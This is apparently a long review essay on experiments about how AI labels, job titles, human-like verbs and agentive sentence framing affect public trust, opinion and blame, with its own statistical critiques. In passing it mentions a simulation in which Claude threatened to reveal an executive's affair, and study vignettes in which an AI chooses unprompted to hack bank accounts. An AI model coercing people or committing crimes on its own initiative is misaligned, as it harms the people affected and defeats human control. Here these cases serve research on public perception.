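The paper's first author, Alvaro Chacon, had earlier argued in a letter that more human-like names could make people more willing to accept algorithms. He compared a year of posts on X (formerly Twitter) by subtracting the percentage of negative conversations from the percentage of positive ones. The difference was 15 percentage points for "algorithm", 6 for "chatbot", 42 for "artificial intelligence" and 54 for "machine learning". The posts cannot establish that names have this effect, because nobody assigned the words at random. People who post about machine learning may be selling it or working on it, while those who post about "the algorithm" are often complaining about what a social network has shown them. In the evaluation story, where people were randomly assigned to see one of the words, "AI" did worse than "algorithm".

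Telling people that they are dealing with AI may make no difference if they already know it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on a system that was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. Compared with no label, a plain notice that the system was AI had no significant effect on any measure of how participants perceived it, and every difference was smaller than 0.08 standard deviations. A notice that warned about sycophancy gave people new information and had a small effect, lowering moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in performance by 0.11.

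### Assistants, managers and teachers

Companies often give their systems a job title. For example, two similar medical products are called a "medical assistant" and an "AI Doctor". Yanit (2025), in *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?*, questions the common assumption that a modest title such as "assistant" makes people more willing to use a product. In three experiments with about 300 participants each, people read about an AI service with either a lower or a higher title and rated their willingness to use it from 1 to 7. They also placed the system on a ladder of social status from 0 to 7.

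| Lower title | Higher title | Willingness, lower title | Willingness, higher title | Gap in perceived status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task assistant | Task manager | 5.14 | 5.46 | 1.44 |
| Teaching assistant | Teacher | 5.22 | 5.54 | 0.71 |
| Credit assistant | Credit analyst | 5.02 | 4.63 | 0.40 |

The higher title did better than the lower one in two experiments and worse in one. Yanit attributes the reversal to how critical the task is. A separate group of 313 people had rated managing a credit score as more personal and risky than tutoring or office work. Yanit's explanation is that people facing a critical task feel vulnerable and look for a helper, and that they protect their own standing by seeing a high-status machine as less human. The ratings of human-likeness fit this explanation, since the higher title raised them by about 0.45 points in the first two experiments and lowered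 them by 0.34 in the third.

The effects are small, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and the three p-values lie between 0.03 and 0.04, which is weak evidence for such a complex explanation. A bigger problem is that no experiment varied both the title and the criticality of the task. The third experiment differs from the others in its task, product and pair of titles. A "credit analyst" may sound like someone who works for the bank and decides whether to lend, and a "credit assistant" like someone on the customer's side. Participants did see the analyst as riskier. The status gap was also smallest in the experiment where the titles made the largest difference to willingness, which would be odd if status were the main cause.

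All six titles are human roles, so the experiments cannot show whether "assistant" makes a system seem more human than "program" would.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, that requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and "AI" with "SI". The change applies to official letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The order gives the new term the US Code's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by humans, so a spam filter would seem to qualify. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) explains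 that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. However, Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The order resembles a very large labeling experiment without a control group, because it changes only the systems' name. But AI developers already generally use the new name, "superintelligence", for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which would include spam filters under the order's definition.

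The new name will probably have some effect on general impressions, since Langer and colleagues found that labels changed how complex, competent and familiar a system seemed. The label studies give less reason to expect the name to change people's minds about whether a machine can read an X-ray better than a doctor. If the name does affect views of particular uses, the evaluation story suggests looking first at uses people already dislike, such as software that rates employees.

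None of these studies tested "super", and their results don't let us predict the direction of its effect. A grander name might suggest competence or a rival. "Sophisticated statistical model" was the best of six labels in one story and the worst in the other, and a higher job title helped in two of Yanit's experiments and hurt in the third. The studies also can't show whether the name would make people more afraid, since none measured how likely or how bad people thought a disaster would be.

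Participants in these experiments also had no reason to connect the label with a politician. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a speaker's choice of words carries information. A listener who hears "Super Intelligence" may now learn more about the speaker's politics than about the software, and react accordingly. Exposure to the new term will also be uneven. Giella found both terms on agency websites, including a State Department page that introduces a program as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

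No published survey seems to have compared how people respond to the old and new terms. Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026) describes an online poll on a replacement name that Trump ran before signing the order and changed after one proposal angered some of his religious followers. A poll of self-selected respondents is not a reliable measure of public opinion, and this one asked which name people liked rather than what they believed about the technology. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), a question from November 5, still used the old term.

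A pollster could easily compare the two names by asking a random half of the sample about "AI" and the other half about "Super Intelligence". With about 3,100 people, the poll would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points on a yes-or-no question. It would need more people to show whether Republicans and Democrats respond differently to the new name.

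## Do human verbs change what readers believe about AI?

Verbs are harder to test than labels, where an experiment needs to change only one noun. An article about AI may describe the system as doing something in almost every sentence, so removing the human verbs means reworking the whole text. Hou and colleagues reworked several pages of real articles this way and tested both versions on people in the United States. The human wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions.

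### Two versions of the same articles

The researchers chose six published texts that seemed to them neither for nor against AI. Three were about large language models: an explainer by the internet company Cloudflare, a feature from *MIT Technology Review* and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model. The other three were about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. The researchers compiled excerpts into packets of seven or eight pages, each drawing on three of the texts, and wrote two versions of each packet.

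To make a sentence describe a system as more human, the researchers used a verb that people associate with humans, made the system the doer of the action, or both. To make the description less human, they did the opposite, changing "the model answers" to "the model outputs an answer". In one pair of sentences, they wrote that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" for the more human version, and "the mechanisms behind them" for the less human one.

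Some edits changed more than the verb. In the human version of one sentence, recommendation systems are "strongly influencing" what people buy, while in the other version, companies use the systems to influence people. The experiment therefore varied both whether the text attributes human abilities to the system and whether it mentions the people behind it.

Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. None had a computing degree or had taken a course on AI. Each answered a survey, read one randomly assigned packet, took a nine-question test on it and answered a second survey. After excluding people with fewer than seven correct answers, the researchers had 718 readers of the four main packets and 97 readers of a fifth packet, which warned about AI. The surveys covered five subjects:

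- **Responsibility:** ranking the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself from most to least responsible for a mishap, such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours.
- **Loss of control:** agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as that humans may become unable to turn off advanced AI.
- **Replacement of workers:** whether AI will match human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years, whether people would prefer it to them, and whether it will replace experts and human company.
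- **Safety testing:** how far testing can prevent flaws, misuse and harm.
- **Societal impact:** whether AI has a positive or negative effect on society.

The researchers compared how much people's answers changed, not just their final answers. Before reading, the group assigned the human version of the language model packet rated AI's impact on society 0.36 points more favorably than the group assigned the other version. After reading, the gap was still 0.36 points. If the researchers had surveyed people only after reading, they could have concluded that the human verbs made people more positive about AI.

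### How strong is the evidence for no effect?

With the two technologies combined, the data favored no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2. The result was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 1.8, for whether people expect AI to match human teachers. Among people who read about language models, the share expecting this rose by about 4 percentage points after the human version and fell by about 1 after the other version. Critics of human wording would predict a difference in this direction, but one such result among 13 outcomes can easily arise by chance.

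The evidence is weaker for each technology on its own. It favored no effect on seven of the 13 outcomes for language models and on ten for recommendation systems, and it was inconclusive on the rest.

Bayes factors depend on the rival hypothesis. Hou and colleagues used a bell curve of possible effects as theirs, centered on zero with a standard deviation of one eighth of the answer scale's width. On a five-point scale this is half a point, which they describe as a small but meaningful effect. That seems too large to expect from a change of wording, since even the packet of warnings lowered ratings of AI's societal impact by only 0.40 points. The published factors therefore probably overstate the support for "no effect".

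The dependence is easy to see in the formula. If *d* is the observed difference, *s* its standard error and *τ* the standard deviation of the bell curve, then

Bayes factor for "no effect" = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp[−(d²/2s²) × τ²/(τ² + s²)]

When *d* is zero, the second part equals 1 and the result depends only on how *τ* compares with *s*. *d* was almost zero for the question of whether people would prefer an AI doctor, where the two language model packets had practically the same effect. With the same data, the Bayes factor for that question is 6.7 using the researchers' bell curve, 3.5 using a curve half as wide, and 10 using a curve one and a half times as wide.

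With the narrower curve, only two of the 13 language model outcomes and three of the 13 recommendation outcomes still reach 3. Hou and colleagues write that their conclusions are not very sensitive to this choice. The choice mostly doesn't affect which hypothesis the data favor, but it does affect how strongly they favor it. The combined results hold up better, and by the formula about nine of the 12 would stay above 3.

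For societal impact, the combined difference between the two wordings was about 0.03 points, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.1. Reading one packet with human verbs therefore probably changes this opinion by no more than about 0.12 points, less than a third of the change that followed the warnings. The experiment cannot distinguish a smaller effect from none.

### What the packet of warnings adds

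The researchers included the fifth packet, which they called "Doomsday", to test whether anything people read in under an hour can change their answers to such questions. Without it, if human verbs had made no difference, the reason might have been that nothing so brief could. The packet had excerpts from a report on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and research by Anthropic in which its model Claude, in a simulation, threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

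After reading it, people rated AI's impact on society less favorably (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favor of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 36.87). Because the survey could detect a change of mind on these two subjects within one session, the absence of a change from human verbs is more informative.

The packet does less to validate the other 11 outcomes. Even after the warnings, the data favored no change on three of them and were inconclusive on the other eight. If several pages about catastrophe do not change whom people hold responsible for a chatbot's mistake, we learn little from finding that verbs didn't either.

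One of the 11, loss of control, probably did change. People who read the warnings ended up more worried about it, relative to the other readers. Agreement fell in every group because the second survey used more extreme statements. Before reading, people were asked whether humans may rely too much on AI, and afterwards whether humans may be unable to turn it off. But agreement fell by only 0.14 points after the warnings, compared with about 0.35 after the packets on language models and 0.72 after those on recommendation systems.

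Whether people read about language models or recommendation systems affected how much they worried about losing control, with a difference of 0.37 points between the two. By a rough calculation, that difference is more than six times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. The choice of verbs had no detectable effect on this worry (the combined Bayes factor was 7.1 in favor of no effect).

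Hou and colleagues suggest that people may respond more to the substance of a text than to its style. The comparison between technologies is better evidence for this than the warnings, because both sets of packets were neutral explainers. The warnings differed from the other packets in facts, tone and wording at once. They reported expert fears and alarming experiments, which could reasonably change a reader's mind however they were worded.

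No version of the warnings had the human verbs removed, so the experiment can't show how much those verbs contributed. "Claude threatened an executive" might sound less alarming if rewritten as "the model output a threatening message". Human verbs could matter more in frightening articles than in the neutral ones that Hou and colleagues deliberately used for their main test.

### Do readers start using the words themselves?

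Human wording could spread because people repeat what they read, even if it changed no opinions. To test this, the researchers asked participants to describe a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, both before and after reading. A language model, GPT-5.4, counted the human phrases in each description.

The two language model packets had similar effects on this measure, with a Bayes factor of 18 in favor of no difference. The result for recommendation systems was inconclusive. The combined Bayes factor was 2.893 in favor of no difference, just below the usual threshold of 3.

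The paper also reports "strong evidence" that the warnings led people to use more human phrases, but the Bayes factor is 2.671, which is inconclusive by the standard in the paper's appendix. The main text calls a slightly larger factor, 2.893, "weak". The pictures before and after reading were also different, so even a clear increase could have come from the second picture. The experiment gives no good reason to think that reading about AI, in either wording, changes how people write about it.

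### Trust in products and cars

Several other experiments measured trust, which is narrower than what people believe about AI. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, had 954 people choose between pairs of fictional products, such as two drones or two services for diagnosing illness online, each described in under 80 words. In every pair, one randomly chosen product had a human-sounding description and the other did not. People chose the product they would trust more for their own use, the one they thought would give better results for its users, or both.

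The descriptions used four kinds of human wording. Some presented the product as a thinker that "knows" or "believes", some as an agent that "monitors" or "chooses", and some as a communicator that "tells" people things. Others used biological terms such as "neural".

People chose the human description in 51.0 percent of 4,985 choices about their own use. If the choices are independent, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so any overall preference for human wording must be slight. People could still prefer human wording for some products and disfavor it for others.

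In the first of two studies by Inie and colleagues, people preferred the "thinker" descriptions, which were used for recommendation systems and personal assistants. The second study used that wording for a tutoring app and a shopping app instead, and the preference disappeared. People choosing for themselves again preferred human wording for recommendation systems and personal assistants, even though these were now described as agents. The preference seems to have had more to do with those products than with any particular kind of verb, such as "thinks" or "knows".

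Of five personal characteristics, only age was linked to people's preferences, and the evidence for that link is weak (combined p = 0.048). People aged 61 to 65 favored human wording and those over 65 favored non-human wording, but the groups had only 26 and 37 people. Knowledge of computers made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that novices are especially easy to sway.

Participants' comments suggest why wording had so little influence on their choices. Many chose what they saw as the lesser of two evils and considered what would happen if the product failed. One preferred a system that recommended hobbies to one that dealt with money. Such differences between the products could easily have mattered more than the verb used to describe them.

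Some comments also revealed a problem with removing human words. One description replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching", and a participant who didn't recognize the product as AI said they would trust it with their data more than any AI. The plainer wording had changed what they thought the product was, so their choice cannot show how they felt about the same product described differently.

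In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) tested whether the choice of adjective affects how people judge AI. Many philosophers object to "trustworthy" because it implies good will, whereas "reliable" only implies that a machine works as expected. The researchers showed 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then asked them about three situations involving AI that assists drivers. The adjective had no significant effect on blame, accountability, confidence or overall acceptance of the technology. The average blame ratings were 3.50 and 3.52 on a five-point scale.

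Two of the eight questions that made up the acceptance score did show a difference. People who had read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more that learning to use it would be easy (p = 0.048) and that such technologies "care about our well-being" (p = 0.003). Only the second result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight questions. But the guidelines for trustworthy AI also said that it should care about ethical norms, and the guidelines for reliable AI did not, so participants may have been repeating what they had just read.

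Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, gave 280 Italians one of three texts: a history of AI, a technical account of what it can do, or a recipe for tiramisu. The texts had no significant effect on how much people trusted AI in six situations. The AI's purpose mattered much more, and trust was highest in insurance, lower in medicine and lowest in personal relationships. In the label experiments, too, the task mattered more than the word.

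The three texts differed in content, and the technical one was also the hardest to understand, so comparing them is not really a test of wording. The results do show that a short introduction may have little effect, since even reading about AI instead of dessert made no clear difference to trust. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect whether the texts' effects varied between areas.

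### Factory workers and students

Collaborative robots, or cobots, are industrial robots that work beside people without a protective fence. In *How Linguistic Framing Affects Factory Workers' Initial Trust in Collaborative Robots*, Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel (2022) gave an online description of a cobot to factory workers who had no experience with cobots. The descriptions varied in how human the robot sounded and whether it seemed to be a partner or a competitor. Human wording increased trust only among workers who saw their relationship with the robot as cooperative.

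That condition makes sense for people whose jobs may be at stake. A worker might like a human-like robot as a colleague but not as a replacement. However, the key result concerns how cooperative the robot seemed to workers, which was not randomly assigned. Workers who saw the robot as a partner may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their trust.

*Vertrauen in Roboter und dessen Beeinflussbarkeit durch sprachliches Framing* (Kopp, 2022), a German doctoral thesis, describes a second experiment in which students worked with a real cobot in a laboratory. This time wording had no significant effect on how students perceived the robot, but working with it increased their trust considerably.

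The two experiments can't show whether the participants or the setting caused the different results, because both changed together. The students and workers differed in their knowledge and attitudes, so wording may affect only people who know little about robots. But the second experiment also replaced an online description with a real machine, and people may learn far more from seeing a robot move than from any adjective.

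### When the chatbot says "I"

A chatbot's use of "I" is an anthropomorphic design feature that users encounter while judging its answers. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, showed 1,530 American adults a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered either in text alone or in text and speech.

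Saying "I" had no consistent effect, but speech made the system seem more human-like and its answers seem more accurate. Adults under 27 rated the system as less human-like and less trustworthy than older people did, although the researchers found no sign that either cue affected the age groups differently. A voice may be a stronger cue than a pronoun, particularly when a chatbot's fluent answers already sound like a person's. The result doesn't show that journalists' verbs are harmless, because news readers may not have any of the system's answers to judge.

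### Why might the effects be so weak?

Hou and colleagues suggest that people may need longer exposure. Their participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, and Inie and colleagues' descriptions take less than a minute to read. The packet of warnings changed some opinions in one session, but the effects of wording might build up more slowly. Someone who follows the news will read thousands of times that AI "thinks" or "decides". Those small influences could add up, or people could stop noticing the words, as they seem to have done with "memory". None of these experiments tested repeated exposure, so they don't show which is more likely.

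Past exposure to human wording complicates even a single-session experiment. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 89 percent had used a chatbot, and most had presumably seen plenty of human wording already, which seven pages without it would not undo. The survey also used human wording with every participant, including an AI that "suggests" an answer. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a few more pages of this wording rather than the effect of years of exposure.

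Participants may also have made up their minds already, which Dorsch and Deroy suggest as a possible reason their adjective did not affect whether people intended to use the technology. The contrast between factory workers and students fits this idea, but Inie and colleagues' result for computer knowledge does not. The warnings in Hou and colleagues' experiment also changed some opinions, so those opinions were not completely fixed.

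Researchers have paid too little attention to whether their measures are sensitive enough to detect effects of wording. Hou and colleagues asked about jobs, safety testing and society, but not about whether a language model thinks, intends or feels, which are the beliefs human verbs should affect first. Wording sometimes mattered in experiments that asked about something closer to these beliefs. Dorsch and Deroy found that it affected answers about whether AI "cares", and Kopp found that it affected how human-like the cobot seemed to factory workers. The title of *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) states a similar result for chatbots, though presenting a chatbot as a companion changes more than a verb.

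Human verbs could make readers attribute more of a mind to AI and still have very little effect on their opinions about its impact on society. Suppose the verbs raise a system's perceived agency by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived agency shifts people's view of AI's societal impact by 0.2 standard deviations. The verbs would then shift that view by 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04 standard deviations. An experiment would need nearly 20,000 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. With 718 people, the smallest effect it would have the same chance of detecting is about 0.2 standard deviations.

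Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring what people believe about an AI's mind. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes attributing experience, such as emotions, from attributing intelligence, such as reasoning. If a verb made a system seem both more intelligent and more emotional, the first belief might raise people's trust and the second might lower it. The average trust rating could then stay the same even though both beliefs had changed.

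The remaining explanation is that human verbs have no effect worth worrying about. This is the best-supported answer for opinions on AI's societal impact and on safety testing after a single reading. It is much less certain for beliefs about minds, which most of these experiments barely measured, and for years of repeated exposure, which none of them tested.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

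Researchers could send people a short AI news digest every weekday for eight weeks, with chance deciding who receives human wording. They would ask about both perceived minds and wider opinions after the first issue, after the last and a month later. Within each wording, half the participants would also receive some extra facts about AI failures. If those facts changed people's answers and the verbs did not, the survey could not be to blame. The explanations predict different results:

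| Explanation | After one issue | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure was too short | Little or no difference | A difference that has grown |
| People had already made up their minds | A difference mainly among people new to AI | The same pattern |
| The questions were insensitive | A difference in perceived minds but not in wider opinions | The same pattern, unless repetition adds to it |
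| Wording has no meaningful effect | No difference | No difference, although the extra facts change opinions |

More than one explanation could be true. The digest would need enough newcomers to AI for a comparison with experienced users. It would also need dozens of articles, because Inie and colleagues got different results when they used the same kind of wording for other products. Researchers would need about 1,600 people for each wording, plus extra to cover dropouts, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two.

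Participants would still come across human verbs elsewhere, which would shrink the difference between the groups. A browser extension that rewrote other AI news in the assigned style, with participants' consent, could reduce this exposure, but it could not change what their friends say or how a chatbot talks about itself.

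## Who gets the blame when AI is the subject of the sentence?

Human verbs may have little effect on people's general opinions of AI. But when people assign blame for a single accident, they often have only a short description to go on, and linguists have reason to expect the subject of the sentence to affect whom they blame.

In 1991 the linguist David Dowty listed the properties that the subject of a transitive verb tends to have, including will, awareness and causal power. A subject doesn't need all of them, and the participant with the most usually becomes the subject. In "the storm broke the window", for example, the storm causes the damage but has no will or awareness.

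Someone who reads "The AI recommended a dangerous cure" might conclude that the AI meant to give advice, or only that the advice came from the AI. Blame can increase even when readers don't infer intent. Petersen and Almor cite an experiment in which people held radon gas more responsible when the text made it the doer, though presumably nobody thought the gas had intentions.

### The napkin and the candle

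The best-known evidence comes from *How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010), in which 236 Stanford students read one of two versions of a story about Mrs. Smith and a restaurant fire. Both versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. Students who read the agentive version, in which she "toppled the candle", blamed her more than the other students did (4.83 against 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 7) and wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 against $689).

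In a second experiment, 179 students learned how much blame an independent panel had given Mrs. Smith. The agentive version still raised the average payment, from $578 to $731, so the wording affected the penalty even when the students knew the panel's verdict.

The third experiment used a real event, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. The 589 participants read either that he "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore", and many also watched the video. They then divided the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake received 39 percent after the first wording and 30 percent after the second, while chance received 34 and 43 percent. Jackson's share hardly differed. The wording still affected Timberlake's share when participants had watched the video.

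*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two restaurant experiments and confirmed the results in English, but had mixed results in Croatian. Replicating the Mrs. Smith story doesn't show how far the effect extends to other accidents. *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023) tested 13 accident stories on 462 Croatian speakers. The wording changed blame in four of the stories but didn't change punishment in any.

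Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether the wording causes the blame or the reverse. Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of London's Old Bailey court from 1674 to 1913 and found guilty verdicts in 76 percent of cases containing "broke it" and 70 percent of those containing "it broke". But witnesses may have said "he broke it" more often when the defendant had clearly done so. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* reports that people who thought an event they watched was intentional were more likely to describe it with transitive verbs. Similarly, a journalist who writes "the AI deleted the files" may already have decided that the AI was at fault.

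### Dr. A.I. gives dangerous advice

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* applied this idea to AI. Participants read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model from the company Health A.I. It had recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold, and the cure put several people in the hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, "a recommendation for a dangerous home cure" was "generated by Dr A.I."

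Petersen and Almor recruited 157 students and analyzed 122, after excluding those who did not finish or could not recall the main points of the story. The students rated the responsibility of the company, the AI and the patients separately, from 1 to 100. The averages were almost the same in the two versions:

| Who is responsible | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
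| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

With so few students, the difference for the AI has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true effect could be fairly large in either direction. The averages also describe few students well, because the most common ratings of the AI were 0, 50 and 100. This pattern would be expected if people disagree about whether a machine can be responsible at all. Petersen and Almor therefore used a regression that relies only on the order of the ratings, and included each student's reported experience with AI.

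Petersen and Almor found an interaction between wording and experience (p = 0.032). Students with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version, but those with more experience did not. Petersen and Almor had expected this result and concluded that experience can "inoculate" people against agentive framing.

The paper also reports a marginally significant main effect of wording on the AI's responsibility (p = 0.06). This is probably the effect for students with almost no experience, not the average across all students. When a regression includes an interaction, the coefficient for wording alone normally applies to people who score zero on the other variable, which here is experience. Researchers can make it apply to people with average experience by subtracting the average from each person's score, but the paper does not mention doing so.

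Experience made a much larger difference than wording. The least experienced quarter of the students gave the AI an average of 60 points, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34. But experience wasn't randomly assigned, so these students may have differed in other ways, such as how much they liked technology.

### Did the company get less blame?

The more important finding for the public would be that agentive wording protects companies. Petersen and Almor report that students held the company, Health A.I., less responsible in the agent version, and that this effect was stronger among students with more experience. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experience inoculates people against the wording. Petersen and Almor suggest that experienced students saw the AI as the cause, as other students did, but were unwilling to blame a machine. On this account, experience kept them from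 blaming the AI but not from holding the company less responsible.

The published statistics do not clearly support this finding. One problem is minor. The reported z of −2.01 for the wording effect corresponds to a p-value of 0.044, not the 0.036 in the paper, although both are below 0.05. A larger problem is the signs of the coefficients. In a regression of this kind,

Effect of wording = b₁ + b₂ × log(experience)

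For the AI's responsibility, b₁ is negative (z = −1.86) and b₂ is positive (z = 2.13). These signs match Petersen and Almor's description if the formula gives the effect of switching from the agent version to the instrument version. On that reading, the switch lowers novices' ratings of the AI's responsibility, and the drop shrinks as experience increases.

The company's coefficients have the same signs (z = −2.01 and 2.42). With the same coding, novices would have held the company more responsible in the agent version, and only experienced students would have held it less responsible. If the coding were reversed, the agent version would lower novices' ratings of the company, but the drop would shrink with experience. Neither coding produces a reduction for everyone that grows with experience. The company's raw average was about 3 points higher in the agent version, so it isn't evidence of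 a general reduction either. A misprinted sign could explain the discrepancy, and another researcher could check because the data are public.

The two stories differ in more than grammar. Only the agent version has Dr. A.I. "try" to give accurate advice and use what it "knew", and only that version calls the advice an error. Only the instrument version mentions "the company's data". An experienced student may know that bad data can cause bad answers, and so might blame the company more. Both versions end with the families preparing to sue the company, which may have suggested to every reader that the company was responsible.

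### A small sample and an unusual stopping rule

Petersen and Almor did not choose their sample size in advance. They recalculated the strength of their statistical model each time they added a participant. The value changed by less than 0.02 over the last fifteen participants, ending at about 0.12, and they took this stability as a sign that 122 people were enough.

Any running estimate eventually settles, even an inaccurate one, because each new participant has less influence than the one before. Fifteen people are also only an eighth of this sample. The figure of 0.12 measures how well wording and experience together explain the ratings of the AI. Experience alone probably accounts for most of it, since its correlation with those ratings was −0.29, which squares to 0.08. The figure could therefore have settled while the effect of wording was still very uncertain.

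The students also had limited experience with AI. Half rated theirs at 10 or less out of 100, and most were in their first two years at the University of South Carolina. The "experienced" students in the paper's graphs were the 42 who rated themselves above the average of about 20. The results are weak evidence about programmers, or about today's students, many of whom use chatbots daily.

*Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* reports a similar experiment, in which an adviser on a healthcare platform gives wrong medical advice that costs a user money. Describing an AI adviser in humanized instead of mechanical terms had no significant effect on blame. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, which used a stronger contrast, people assigned an art program more responsibility when it was described as an AI artist than when it was described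 as a human artist's tool. Those descriptions changed more than the grammar, because they also gave different accounts of who made the picture.

### What readers' eyes can add

Ratings show only what people are willing to say when asked. For his doctoral dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, Petersen (2025) also tracked readers' eye movements. Readers usually slow down at a word that doesn't fit what came before, such as a verb that normally needs a living subject when the subject is a machine. Petersen found that agentive framing made such verbs easier to read with an AI as the subject.

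He also found that agentive framing can make AI seem more responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones. This suggests that the framing affects how responsible people think the AI is, not just how much they dislike it. Dislike alone should lead people to give the AI more blame for failures but no more credit for successes.

Petersen concludes that agentive framing carries a high risk of "unconscious AI anthropomorphism", especially for readers who already hold anthropomorphic beliefs. But the eye movements could have a less worrying explanation. After several sentences in which an AI does things, readers may find another one easier to read because it is more familiar, whatever they think about machines. The role of existing beliefs is also uncertain, because in the Dr. A.I. experiment, people's scores on a questionnaire about their general tendency to anthropomorphize did not help predict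 how responsible they held the AI.

### Does blaming the AI excuse the company?

A company would benefit from agentive framing only if blame for the AI replaced blame for the company. Whether it appears to do so in an experiment may depend on how the researcher measures blame. Suppose a reader rates the company's blame at 80 out of 100 and the AI's at 20. Describing the AI in more human terms raises its rating to 40 and leaves the company's at 80. If the reader instead had to divide 100 percent of the blame between them in the same proportions, the company's share would fall from 80 to 67 percent, even though the reader blamed the company as much as before.

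Joo used both methods in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*. In the first of three studies, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service labeling Black people as gorillas. They divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. They also rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale. Each extra point was associated with a share of responsibility 3.8 percentage points higher for the AI and 3.0 points lower for the company, though this correlation doesn't show cause.

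In the second study, Joo described the AI to some participants as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man with a dog and a love of hiking. People blamed this AI more than one without a biography. But they rated each party on a separate scale, and they did not blame the company significantly less. In the third study, 101 people again had to divide 100 percent of the blame, this time among five parties. They gave a larger share to an AI called Tony, who played the guitar, than to a nameless one, and they gave the company a smaller share when the AI was Tony.

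The third study's evidence is weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company. Ordinary two-tailed tests would give about 0.09 for each. The text also stated that Tony could "make intentional decisions", which is a reason to blame him and not just a way of describing him. Joo advises caution because the results depended on how people assigned blame, and notes that people always blamed the company more than the AI.

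In the rankings that Hou and colleagues used, one party also has to move down when another moves up, but their evidence still favored no effect of human verbs. Nor does a fixed total of blame always harm the other people involved. In the Super Bowl experiment, Timberlake's share of the blame rose as the share assigned to chance fell.

### When the facts change

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used separate scales from 0 to 100 throughout. In their stories, an AI hacks bank accounts. Sometimes a user orders the crime (misuse), and sometimes the AI chooses it without being told to (misalignment). The average ratings of blame were:

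| What happened | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| The user asks for money, a language model plans the hacking and a tool carries it out | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) |

The AI performs the action in every story, so these results show the influence of facts more than grammar. Blame for the AI rose by 26 points when it chose the crime itself, while the wording of the Dr. A.I. story changed the average by less than one point. People still blamed humans more. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person chose hacking, the person's blame was about 94.

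Another experiment added the developer, who had either ignored the results of safety tests or not done any. Blame for the AI was 49 when the user ordered the crime and 68 when the AI chose it, but blame for the developer did not differ significantly between the two stories. This counts against the idea that people who blame the AI more will automatically blame its developer less. However, the developer's failing also differed between the stories, and a worse failing could have hidden a shift of blame from the developer to the AI.

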